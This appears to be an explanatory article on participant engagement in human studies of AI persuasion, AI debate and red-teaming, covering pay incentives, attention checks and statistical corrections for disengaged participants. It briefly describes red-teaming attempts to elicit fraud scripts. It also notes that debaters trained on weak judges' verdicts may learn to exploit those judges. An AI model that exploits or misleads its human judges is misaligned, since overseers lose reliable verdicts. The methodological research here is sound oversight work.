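# Participant engagement in human studies of AI persuasion and oversight

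## Why these studies depend on participants who pay attention

Participant engagement is the extent to which people in a study read the material, think about the questions and attempt the task. Every science that studies people has to deal with participants who do less than this. AI researchers now face the same problem because they use people to measure AI systems, mainly in three kinds of study. Persuasion experiments test whether a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can change a person's opinion. Debate experiments test whether a person can work out the truth by watching two AIs argue. In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find its weaknesses before someone else does. Researchers recruit most participants over the internet, pay them by the task and rarely see what they are doing during the study.

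### Three example tasks

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader for two to ten exchanges, and then rated the proposal again. The chat typically took about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between participants who talked to a persuader and the control group. It was about 14 points for the AI in the first two experiments, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters before any coaching.

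*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) uses short detective stories with known solutions for its debate task. One language model accuses the real culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect, and neither may invent evidence. The participant, called the judge, has not read the story, and names the culprit after reading six speeches in order. Liu and colleagues rewrote some of the speeches so that one side used more words, jargon or fallacies, or insisted more on an early piece of information. Across 369 judges, these changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

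Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI or person argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. The consultant argues equally hard whether that answer is right or wrong. If judges find the truth as often after a consultancy as after a debate, the opponent has not improved their accuracy.

In a typical red-teaming task, a worker gets a chat window and a goal the model should refuse, such as writing a script for defrauding pensioners. The worker tries different approaches over several messages, then the worker or a reviewer rates how harmful the replies were. Developers count the successful attempts and use the transcripts to fix the model.

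### The participant as the instrument

Each of these tasks relies on people for its measurements. In a persuasion experiment, the only measurement is the change in a participant's rating, and in a debate experiment it is the judge's verdict. Red-teaming depends on people in a slightly different way, because the record looks the same whether a worker gave up early or nobody could break the model.

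The case for taking this human component seriously goes back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), an essay by two researchers then at OpenAI. The essay starts from a common plan for aligning AI (making it reliably do what people want), which is to ask people many questions about what is better or worse and train a model on the answers. If people answered reliably, only the machine learning would remain uncertain. But people lack expertise, run out of time and have biases, so how a developer questions them affects what the model learns.

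Debate is one proposal for getting better answers out of fallible people. Two AIs argue for competing answers to a question, and a human judge declares the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, one AI proposes a holiday in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller might never have thought of the passport, but can follow the exchange and decide. The method is attractive because checking an argument can be easier than coming up with it, so judges may reach answers they could not have reached alone.

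The method rests on the hypothesis that the argument most convincing to a human is also true and useful. The AIs learn only from verdicts, so training produces honest debaters if honest arguments win and skilled misleaders if misleading ones do. Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier. It adds to a strong judge's reasoning and removes bias, but with a weak judge, the best debating strategy may be to exploit the weakness. They suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they call this only an intuition and do not know whether most people are above the threshold.

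As a remedy, they proposed running experiments on judges straight away, with people playing the debaters because the language models of 2019 could not sustain a debate. Language models can now do so, as the detective experiment shows, but the question about judges remains.

Irving and Askell mostly discuss judges' reasoning and biases, but judges' effort matters for the same reason. A judge who skips the rebuttals rewards whichever AI made the more impressive opening argument, and training on such verdicts would teach the AIs to neglect rebuttal. This is also a problem outside experiments. Irving and Askell expected that aligning an advanced system this way might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. A workforce of that size could be much like the online participants that researchers use today.

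### Pay by the task

On Prolific, a recruitment platform designed for academic research, researchers post a study with an estimated duration and a reward. The reward must come to at least £6 or $8 an hour based on that estimate, and it stays the same however long a participant takes. Researchers can add bonuses, such as for correct answers, and by default they must pay everyone who completes the study.

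Researchers can also reject a submission, which leaves the participant unpaid. Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected?* lists grounds including exceptionally fast completion, failed attention checks (items whose right answer is obvious to anyone who reads them), deliberately low effort, and AI-generated text. Prolific removes people who collect too many rejections, and according to its *Submissions guide*, a participant's acceptance rate helps determine who gets priority for new studies.

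Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the older marketplace that much of the research in this field relied on, worked similarly but left more to the buyer. It paid people a few cents at a time for small jobs, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, and stopped accepting work on 30 September 2026, after 21 years. The people who posted jobs had up to 30 days to approve or reject each piece of work, and Amazon took no part in the decision. CloudResearch's *Rejecting Workers* warned researchers that a rejected worker lost the fee and part of the approval rating that their future work depended on.

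Researchers on Prolific and Mechanical Turk screen participants by approval rate. Liu and colleagues accepted only Prolific users with a rate of 100%, and a common cut-off on Mechanical Turk was 95%. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers, Not Recruitment Platforms*, caution that a high rate doesn't guarantee good data, although a low one may signal poor data. This is unsurprising, since the rate reflects only the poor work that earlier researchers noticed and chose to reject.

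A fixed fee rewards speed, and in the detective study, saving time could earn participants more than judging accurately. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $18 an hour, plus 50 cents for naming the true culprit. With two suspects, guessing at random earns 25 cents on average, so perfect judgement adds at most another 25 cents. A participant who saves five minutes and spends them on another study at Prolific's minimum rate earns about 67 cents. Liu and colleagues limited the scope for this by holding each speech on screen for a minimum time, and they excluded 31 of 400 people who read implausibly fast or failed a check on the story. Even with these measures, participants had more financial incentive to appear diligent than to think carefully.

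Persuasion experiments cannot pay participants for correct answers, because an opinion has no correct value. Hackenburg and colleagues could promise £1,000 to their best human persuaders, but they could not offer the people being persuaded a similar prize for changing their minds by the right amount.

Cuskley and Sulik put the responsibility on researchers, who set the pay and length of the task. They find it unsurprising that people rush through a long, poorly paid survey to improve their hourly wage. Data quality differs between platforms, but this incentive exists on all of them.

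AI companies also hire people through contractor firms, which recruit workers for a client, sometimes train them, and often pay by the hour. Hourly pay removes the reward for finishing early, but it can reward workers for taking longer than necessary. If the firm sets quotas, workers are again under pressure to work fast.

### Four ways of not doing the task

Participants can fail to engage in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Inattention means not taking in the material, for example because the participant is skimming or has a television on. Satisficing means giving an answer that is good enough to get through the task instead of working out the best one. Rule-gaming means following the letter of a study's rules or bonus scheme without doing what they were meant to encourage. The fourth is handing the task to an AI, either by using a chatbot to help produce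 a response (an AI-assisted response) or by having a survey agent, an AI program that completes studies by itself, take the participant's place entirely. The table gives an example of each.

| Failure | Persuasion chat | Judging a debate | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Skims the AI's messages and puts the slider back roughly where it was | Leaves each speech on screen until the timer runs out | Overlooks which harms the study is about |
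| Satisficing | Accepts the case because it contains many facts | Sides with whoever sounds more expert | Tries one obvious request, meets a refusal and stops |
| Rule-gaming | Types "ok" until the minimum number of turns is done | Finds the story's published solution online and collects the bonus | Resubmits one working trick in new words for a bonus per success |
| Handing the task to an AI | Pastes in a chatbot's replies | Asks a chatbot who did it | Has a chatbot write every attack |

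Whether a behavior counts as a failure sometimes depends on the study's aim. A red-teamer who uses a chatbot may be doing excellent work if the aim is to find flaws, and spoils the result only if the study is measuring what people can do. Rule-gaming is harder to reject than the other three failures. Those correspond fairly well to Prolific's grounds for rejection, but a participant who games the rules has met every stated requirement, so the researcher has no grounds to reject their work.

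Satisficing has the longest history of the four and is the hardest to separate from normal thinking. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in the 1950s to challenge theories in which people weigh every option and choose the best. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, he argued that people settle for an option that is good enough because gathering information takes effort and many consequences can't be known. Simon didn't blame people for this, which he saw as a sensible way to cope with limited minds.

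The psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of satisficing to surveys in 1991. To answer carefully, a respondent must search memory for relevant information and combine it into a judgement. Some respondents do this incompletely or with bias, and others skip it. They may pick the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question asserts, give very different things the same rating, or say that they don't know. Krosnick argued that harder tasks, lower ability and lower motivation all make satisficing more likely.

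All three can operate in a persuasion chat. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds in a chat of typical length. Nobody could verify claims that fast while also typing replies. A participant who treats the number of facts as a sign of a good case is satisficing, but better pay might not change that.

### People, or people who were not trying?

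When a study finds that people are easily persuaded or judge badly, the result may be true of people in general or only of people who were not trying. Krosnick's causes suggest a way to tell. Higher stakes or more committed participants should change a result caused by low motivation, but not one caused by a task that was too hard or by a lack of ability. In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, a debate on theoretical computer science, the lay judge made an honest mistake. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. More effort from the judge might have achieved little, and Irving and Askell's remedy was to let the judge ask questions.

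In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) let Prolific users stop after two turns for the same fixed fee. Conversations with the persuasive AI still averaged seven turns and nine minutes, from which the researchers infer that people were engaged. This makes it unlikely that most participants were doing the bare minimum, although time spent chatting is weak evidence of critical thought.

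The other reply comes from the 2026 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. They argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by inattention, or by participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The argument seems strong against those two explanations, at least for the part of the effect that lasted. It is weaker against satisficing, because a person can accept a claim without scrutiny and go on believing it, and these participants were largely unable to tell the AI's accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

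How much participants' inattention matters depends on whom the study is supposed to represent. Irving and Askell regard alignment as engineering, so developers can train their judges and drop those who give poor data, provided that the filter does not introduce too much bias. On that view, a result from half-attentive judges is weak evidence of what a selected and well-paid panel could do. But when a developer buys its verdicts from a crowd at a fixed price per task, half-attentive judges are part of the system. Persuasion studies raise the same issue, since a campaign cannot choose only the voters who read carefully.

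## How disengaged participants change a result

Disengaged participants can make an effect look smaller, larger or reversed, depending on what they do instead of the task and how researchers deal with them afterwards. Random guessing is the simplest case because its consequences are predictable.

### Random answers shrink a difference

Suppose that judges must choose between two suspects. A share q of them picks at random and is right half the time, while the rest read carefully and are right with probability a. Across all the judges,

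observed accuracy = (1 − q)a + 0.5q

A mixture model treats the sample as two kinds of people: careful judges and a share q who guess. Suppose careful judges are right 80% of the time after a debate and 70% of the time after a consultancy, and 20% of judges guess in both conditions. If guessers are right half the time, the researcher observes 74% and 66%. Guessing adds the same 0.5q to both figures, which cancels out in the comparison, so the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − q), or 8 points instead of 10. This shrinkage is called attenuation.

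Smaller differences take larger samples to detect. The number of participants a study needs is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the effect. If a fifth of participants guess, the effect shrinks to 0.8 of its original size, so keeping the same power (the chance of detecting a real effect) takes 1/0.8², or about 1.56 times as many people, assuming answers vary as much as before. Right-or-wrong answers vary more as accuracy approaches 50%, which raises the factor to about 1.76. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 291 judges per condition if all are careful, and about 512 if a fifth are guessing. Removing people is tempting because researchers who could spot every guesser in advance would need to recruit only about 364 per condition and turn the guessers away.

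Random answers also pull simple percentages towards 50%. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) analyzes this bias in a technique for asking about embarrassing behavior. A respondent sees two statements, one about being willing to bribe a police officer and one about the month of their mother's birth, and reports only whether exactly one of them is true. The answer doesn't reveal whether that person would pay a bribe, but researchers know how common the birth months are, so they can estimate the share of people who would. The instructions are fairly confusing, and earlier studies estimated that 12% to 30% of respondents answered at random. If 10% of people would really pay a bribe and 20% answer at random, the estimate comes out at 18%.

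The same distortion could affect people who rate AI output. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are harmful, and raters label a fifth of the replies by tossing a coin and the rest correctly. They would label 11.6% of the replies as harmful.

If researchers know q, they can reverse the formula and recover the careful judges' accuracy:

a = (observed accuracy − 0.5q) / (1 − q)

Researchers can estimate how many participants were guessing without knowing which ones. Atsusaka and Stevenson estimate the careless share from an anchor question, whose true answer across the population is already known. A debate study could similarly use a question that every attentive judge would get right. If 10% of judges get it wrong, about 20% are guessing, since half of the guessers will be right by luck. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) reports error rates of 12.7% to 19.7% on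 such a question in four surveys, which would imply that 25% to 39% of respondents were guessing if guessing caused all the errors. However, some respondents who answered incorrectly may have tried hard and misunderstood the instructions.

Another option is to ask the same thing twice. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight well-known studies in which people choose between options with varying features, and found that much of the variation in answers was effectively random noise. Their correction needs only one repeated task per respondent, according to the software's R-universe page, *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*. In the mixture model, if careful people always repeat their answer, a 10% rate of changed answers again implies that 20% of people are guessing. Both approaches assume that people guess as often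 on the extra question as on the rest of the study, and that their guesses are random.

### Shortcuts can push a result either way

People who want to finish quickly may have easier habits than choosing at random. A judge could side with the longer argument, or with the first one. If the shortcut gives the right answer with probability h, observed accuracy is (1 − q)a + qh, and the observed difference between two conditions is

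(1 − q)(a₁ − a₀) + q(h₁ − h₀)

When some participants are disengaged, the measured difference between two conditions has two parts. The first is the true difference, made smaller because only the engaged participants show it. The second comes from disengaged participants who take a shortcut, and it is zero only if the shortcut works equally well in both conditions. Otherwise it can add to the true difference, cancel it or outweigh it.

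Researchers can make a preference for the first argument harmless by having the honest debater open half of the debates, so that h is 0.5. If the honest debater always opened, this preference would raise accuracy. Atsusaka and Stevenson make a similar point about surveys, where simple design choices can make most uncooperative strategies behave like random answering.

A preference for longer speeches is a bigger problem when the study varies length. Suppose length doesn't affect careful judges, but 20% of judges always choose the longer speech. Lengthening one side's speech would then move verdicts by 10 points, because those judges would go from splitting evenly to all choosing that side. That is slightly more than the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues found across their rewritten speeches, only some of which had added words. A result of this size could therefore come from a minority of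 judges who barely read, or from a weaker bias in everyone. Researchers would need better judges in the first case and changes to the debate itself in the second.

In a persuasion experiment, a participant who ignores the chat and repeats their earlier rating shows no change, which pulls the average effect towards zero. Demand effects push the average the other way. They occur when participants guess that the researchers want agreement and move the slider towards the AI's position to oblige them. Suppose that careful participants move by 10 points, 10% of the sample repeats its earlier answer, and another 10% echoes the AI and moves by 50 points. Together, the two disengaged groups raise the average change to 13 points, so the study overstates the AI's effect on careful participants.

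Echoing matters most when the control group chats about something neutral and so has no position to echo. When a study compares AI and human persuaders, both argue for a position, so echoing cancels out if it is equally common with each, which it might not be. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and elite debaters' replies averaged 54. The researchers acknowledge that people may treat the number of arguments as a cue to the strength of a case, and their data cannot separate this from other explanations, such as each extra claim persuading people a little more.

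The share of disengaged people can also differ between conditions, for instance because a debate takes longer to read than a consultancy. Suppose careful judges are 75% accurate after a consultancy and 80% accurate after a debate, but 10% of judges guess after a consultancy and 30% guess after a debate. Observed accuracy is then 72.5% for consultancy and 71% for debate, so the better format looks worse. The result is accurate for these judges, but it does not show that debate fails to help people who read it.

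### Removing people after the experiment has begun

Researchers can safely drop disengaged participants before randomly assigning people to conditions. Once the treatment has begun, it can affect who fails a check for engagement, so the people who remain in each condition may no longer be comparable. Dropping participants at this stage is called post-treatment exclusion.

Suppose an experiment has 100 people in a debate condition and 100 in a control condition. In each condition, 50 people are careful and answer correctly 80% of the time, and 50 are careless and answer correctly 50% of the time. The debate has no effect, so both groups score 65%. Everyone then takes an attention check about what they read. The debate is longer than the control material, so 30 careless people fail the check in the debate condition, compared with 10 in the control condition. After the researcher drops everyone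 who failed, the debate condition has 70 people and 50 correct answers, or 71.4%, and the control condition has 90 people and 60 correct answers, or 66.7%. The debate appears to have raised accuracy by 4.8 points. A larger sample would not remove this bias, and would make the researcher more confident in the false result.

Excluding judges who fail the check can distort the result even if equal numbers fail in each condition. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows this with a deliberately extreme example, which also works for debates. Suppose there are three equal groups of judges. The first group passes the check only after a debate and always names the culprit. The second passes only after a consultancy and never names the culprit. The last group passes after either and never names the culprit. A third of judges fail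 in each condition, and the format changes nobody's verdict, but the remaining judges score 50% after a debate and 0% after a consultancy.

Aronow and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data when they repeated a survey experiment about nuclear weapons with 2,733 Mechanical Turk workers. Participants read that a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory had a 90% chance of success and that a conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version. They then had to say whether the nuclear option was equally, moderately or much more effective. The share who failed this check differed negligibly between the 90% version (6.4%) and the 45% version (7.5%), but women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the 90% version and 63.7% in the 45% version.

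The exclusions also changed the result. The original study dropped everyone who failed the check, and found majority support for a nuclear strike only when the conventional option was down to 45%. When Aronow and colleagues kept everyone, support was nearly the same in the 70% and 45% versions. Many of the people who failed had seen the drop to 70% as a large one, so the check had removed people for disagreeing with the researchers about what counts as "moderate". Excluding them weakened the study's main finding, that people care more about effectiveness than about a taboo on nuclear weapons.

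Excluding participants can even reverse an estimated effect. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, showed Mechanical Turk workers a short biography of a Colorado judge. Some versions added that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This endorsement lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among participants who then placed themselves close to the judge politically, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points. The endorsement had made the judge look more conservative, so this analysis compared conservatives who saw the endorsement with more centrist people who didn't.

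Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. They found that 35 of them had dropped participants or adjusted the analysis using something the treatment might have affected. They warn that this can bias the result by any amount in either direction, and that statistical tests cannot rule the bias out.

Participants who leave a study early can also change its result. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (Samii, Wang and Zhou, 2023) describes an experiment in which people chatted online with a supporter of another political party, but only some of them knew their partner's party. Of the 986 people who started, 469 finished the final survey, and the completion rate was higher among those who knew. People who are very interested in politics might stay to talk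 to a political opponent but get bored and leave if they don't know their partner's party. If so, the people who finished in the two conditions already differed in political interest before the chat. This is called differential attrition, and it is a risk in any persuasion study that lets participants leave a chat early.

### Keeping the conditions comparable

The cleanest remedy is to screen people before assigning them to conditions. The treatment cannot affect a check that comes before it, so the comparison between conditions remains fair. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues required people to pass a writing test before taking part in their 2025 study.

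Screening usually misses some careless participants. Suppose that 20% of recruits are careless, and that a screener catches 60% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of careful people. Careless people still make up 9.5% of those who pass, and a true difference of 10 points shows up as about 9. People who pass at the start may also stop paying attention later. The larger problem is that the result describes only the kind of people who pass, which matters less in a study of selected judges than in a study of voters.

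Measuring something before the treatment can change how participants react to it. For instance, an attention check before the treatment could make people read an AI's claims more critically than they normally would. But measuring afterwards risks the biases described above. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyze this trade-off in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*.

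Researchers can instead keep everyone, including those who fail a check, in the condition they were assigned to. This is an intention-to-treat analysis:

effect = average outcome of everyone assigned to the treatment − average outcome of everyone assigned to the control

In the worked example, analyzing everyone who was randomized gives 65% minus 65%, which is the correct answer of zero. Aronow and colleagues recommend this as the main analysis. It relies on random assignment and on having an outcome for everybody, so researchers should keep collecting answers from people who fail the check. Disengaged participants still attenuate the estimate, so the study needs a larger sample. The estimate also describes the effect of offering the treatment to this mix of engaged and disengaged people.

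Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share of participants who engaged corrects the attenuation only if the treatment has no effect on disengaged people. With 20% guessing, an observed 8 points becomes 8/0.8, or the true 10. But Aronow and colleagues caution that someone who fails a check may still respond to the treatment. In the persuasion example with the echoing participants, dividing 13 points by 0.8 gives about 16, which is further from the true 10 than the original 13.

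### When the answers are missing

If people leave before giving a final answer, intention-to-treat analysis cannot include them without some assumption about what they would have said. In persuasion studies, researchers can fill in each missing final rating with the one from before the chat:

missing final rating = rating before the treatment

Researchers can fill in missing final answers by assuming that people who left had not changed their minds. If 3.5% of a persuasion group leaves and the rest move by 10 points, this lowers the average only to 9.65 points. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left the various parts of Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, with some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. Filling in the gaps this way did not change the study's main results. However, the method overstates the effect if the AI annoyed the people who left and pushed them away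 from its position. If they had moved 20 points away, the true average would be about 9 points. Debate studies can use the method only if judges give a verdict before they see any arguments.

A more pessimistic approach is to calculate the best and worst results that the missing answers allow. For right-or-wrong answers, *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) describes filling the gaps with all 1s or all 0s. This gives a range for the effect that is often too wide to be useful.

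Lee bounds are narrower, at the price of an extra assumption. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, assumes that being in one condition rather than the other can only make people more likely to leave, or only make them less likely to. This is known as monotonicity. The condition that keeps more people then contains some who would have left the other one. Nobody knows who they are, but their share of those remaining is

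share to trim = (higher retention rate − lower retention rate) / higher retention rate

The researcher removes that share of participants from the top of the results in the condition that kept more of its participants, then compares the two conditions. The researcher then repeats the comparison, removing the same share from the bottom instead. Apart from sampling error, the true effect for people who would have stayed in either condition lies between the two estimates.

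Suppose that the 40 people who failed the check in the worked example had left instead. Retention would be 70% in the debate condition and 90% in the control condition. Trimming the control group to match means removing 0.2/0.9, or 22%, of its remaining participants, which is 20 of 90. Removing 20 who answered correctly leaves 40 right out of 70, or 57.1%, while removing 20 who answered incorrectly leaves 60 out of 70, or 85.7%. The debate group scored 71.4%, so the effect could be anywhere from −14.3 to +14.3 percentage points.

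The table compares the methods on this example, where the true effect is zero. The last row uses bounds from Aronow and colleagues that do not assume monotonicity and therefore must trim both conditions.

| Analysis | Debate accuracy | Control accuracy | Estimated effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone (needs all the answers) | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Ignore those who failed or left | 71.4% | 66.7% | +4.8 |
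| Fill gaps with all right or all wrong | 50% to 80% | 60% to 70% | −20 to +20 |
| Lee bounds | 71.4% | 57.1% to 85.7% | −14.3 to +14.3 |
| Bounds without monotonicity | 66.7% to 83.3% | 50% to 100% | −33.3 to +33.3 |

The width of Lee bounds depends mainly on the gap in retention, and much less on how many people are missing overall. Lee developed them to study a US training program for disadvantaged young people, where wages were missing for anyone without a job. Ninety weeks after the program assigned places, 54% of wages were missing, but the bounds on its effect on wages ran only from 4.2% to 4.3%. If retention is equal and monotonicity holds, there is nothing to trim and a simple comparison is valid. Equal failure rates are misleading in Aronow and colleagues' example because some judges fail only after a debate and others only after a consultancy, which breaks monotonicity.

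When attrition differs more between conditions, only large effects keep a clear direction under Lee bounds. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, had to trim 24% of the control group for one task and 29% for another. The estimated loss of 4.96 points on the first task had bounds of −7.01 to −3.34, so it remained a loss. The estimated gain of 0.77 points on the second had bounds of −1.58 to +1.90, so its direction is unknown. This problem is much smaller in persuasion studies with low attrition. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, at most 5% of matched participants left without a final rating, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders stayed positive under Lee bounds even where attrition differed between conditions.

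Monotonicity is hard to verify, and a small violation can matter. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the assumption does not quite hold and the true effect is zero, but the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46. Monotonicity may also fail in the political conversation experiment that Samii and colleagues reanalyzed, since learning that a partner is a political opponent could attract some people and repel others. Their method uses what researchers knew about participants beforehand to calculate bounds within groups of similar people. This can narrow the range, and it requires monotonicity only within each group. Montgomery and colleagues note that researchers with money left can also tighten bounds by tracking down a random sample of dropouts and asking for their answers.

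### Comparing people with different levels of attention

Researchers need not choose a single cut-off for who counts as engaged. They can measure attention before assignment, for example by counting how many of three checks a person passes, and estimate the effect separately at each level k:

effect at level k = average treated outcome at level k − average control outcome at level k

The comparison at each level of attention is fair because attention was measured before the treatment. It also helps distinguish between the possibilities described earlier in this section. If an AI's persuasive effect grows with attention, disengaged participants were probably diluting it. If the effect is largest among the least attentive, echoing or reliance on shortcuts is a more likely explanation, and the AI may have less influence over people who read carefully.

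Estimating an effect separately at each level of attention makes each estimate less precise, because it uses only part of the sample. With four equal groups, the margin of error roughly doubles. Attentive people may also be better educated or more interested in the subject, so attention may not be the cause of a difference between levels. Testing whether it is would require an experiment that randomly varied how attentive people were, for instance by changing their incentives.

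## Attention checks and measures of engagement, and how well they work

Researchers measure attention by asking questions that an attentive person should get right, or by recording behavior, such as time spent on a page. Many then exclude participants who do badly. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) found that 42% of the articles in the 2019 volume of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* used attention checks to exclude participants.

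### The main instruments

The table gives an invented example of each instrument for a study in which people judge AI debates about a detective story. Any of them can classify an inattentive person as attentive, and all except the minimum viewing time, which nobody can fail, can also make the opposite mistake.

| Instrument | Example | How an engaged person might fail | How a disengaged person might pass |
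|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response item | "Select 'slightly disagree' here" | Clicks the next option by mistake | Recognizes the format |
| Instructional manipulation check | A paragraph about hobbies ends by telling the reader to ignore the question and type a phrase | Answers the visible question out of habit | Scans long paragraphs for the trick |
| Comprehension check | "How many of the two suspects are guilty?" | Misunderstands unclear instructions | Guesses, or retries until it works |
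| Recall question | "Where did the second speaker place the gardener at midnight?" | Forgets a detail that didn't affect the verdict | Guesses from the options |
| Mock vignette | A news item about a burglary, with questions, shown before the debate | Finds the passage hard | Reads this passage and then loses interest |
| Writing screener | "Explain in three sentences how you would test an alibi" | Writes poorly in a second language | Pastes in a chatbot's answer |
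| Minimum viewing time | The "next" button appears after 20 seconds | Cannot fail, but may have to wait | Looks at another window |
| Reading speed or time on page | A 300-word speech stays open for 40 seconds | Reads quickly | Leaves the page open |
| Message count | Six questions to the AI debater | Needs only one good question | Types "ok" six times |

An instructed-response item detects people who aren't reading the questions at all, while an instructional manipulation check is meant to detect people who skip instructions. *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) introduced the second kind with a page that seemed to ask about sports, but whose instructions told readers to click on the page's title instead. Comprehension checks and recall questions test whether participants took in the rules or the material, so they also depend on memory and ability.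 A writing screener tests whether a participant can and will write sentences, and some researchers have used GPT-4 to screen for engagement. Message counts and times require no extra effort from participants, but they measure activity rather than attention.

Researchers can also look for contradictions between a participant's answers, using questions that don't look like tests on their own. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Someone who agrees with both statements in a pair is probably not reading them.

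### Whether people who fail respond differently

If a check works, people who fail it should respond less to an experiment's manipulation. Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this with 213 people at New York University, who imagined being on a hot beach and said how much they would pay for a soda. A friend was going to buy it from either a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store, and the two versions differed by only a few words. Afterwards, 46% failed the instructional manipulation check. People who passed offered $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed showed no significant difference, and the effect disappeared when the researchers analyzed everyone together. However, the difference in effect between those who passed and those who failed was not statistically significant.

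People who failed the check might have been careless, or they might not care where a soda comes from. To find out, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave another 144 people the check at the start and made anyone who failed try again until they passed. Fifty people failed at first, and 35 passed on the second attempt. After passing, these 50 offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else. This suggests that people who failed had not been reading. Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore recommend using the check early to make careless participants read carefully, which also avoids losing data.

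Later, much larger evidence is less favorable. Four laboratories tested 20 newly discovered effects on online panels, repeating each experiment five times and placing an attention check at the end. Lundmark and colleagues analyzed 66 of these data collections, with about 194,000 respondents, 40% of whom failed the check. The average effect was 0.06 among people who passed and 0.02 among people who failed, which suggests that some of those who failed were paying attention. An effect of 0.02 is about what would appear if a third of them had paid as much attention as those who passed and the rest had paid none.

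Dropping everyone who failed raised the average effect only from 0.05 to 0.06. Of the 66 effects, 57 were statistically significant both before and after, two gained significance and two lost it. Losing 40% of a sample widens the margin of error by about 29%, which is more than the roughly 20% gain in effect size, so on average the exclusions probably made these studies slightly worse at detecting effects.

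Lundmark and colleagues found that the gap between people who passed and people who failed depended on the type of check. The gap was largest (0.08) when the check asked which version of the experiment they had read, and it was 0.04 for blunt instructed-response items. They found no gap for the long trap paragraph, which is close to Oppenheimer and colleagues' original idea, or for the question asking people whether the researchers should use their data.

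The advantage of asking about the experiment itself calls for some caution, because all these checks came after the treatment. Checks at that stage can cause bias, and questions about the treatment are especially prone to it. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, also point out that researchers almost always ask such questions at the same point in the procedure, so they cannot tell whether the order affects the results.

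### Mock vignettes

A mock vignette tests people on realistic material before random assignment. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, wrote passages of about 140 words that resembled the material in political experiments. One described a dispute over public access to government-funded research. Participants then said what the article was about and how long publishers could currently withhold such research (one year). The researchers estimated each experiment's effect separately for each score on these questions.

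In a national sample, an argument against forgiving student loans lowered support by 3.8 percentage points among people who got none of three questions right, and by nearly 20 points among people who got all three. In a larger study combining four experiments, the average effect rose from 0.28 standard deviations at the lowest score to 0.76 at the highest. In one experiment, people who had failed the mock question also spent less time on a later passage, averaging 28 seconds compared with 68 seconds for those who had passed.

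Kane and colleagues compared mock vignettes with trap questions in a survey of 9,000 people and found a modest advantage for the vignettes. People who did well on the vignettes did about 8 percentage points better on factual questions about the later experiment than people who did well on the trap questions. A debate study could do the same by giving every judge a short practice debate and a few questions about what each side said.

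Older people generally scored higher, and non-White respondents typically scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower than White respondents. Education and political interest had no consistent effect. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, had already found that passing trap questions was related to politically relevant characteristics. They recommended using several questions and reporting results at different levels of attention.

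### Different checks flag different people

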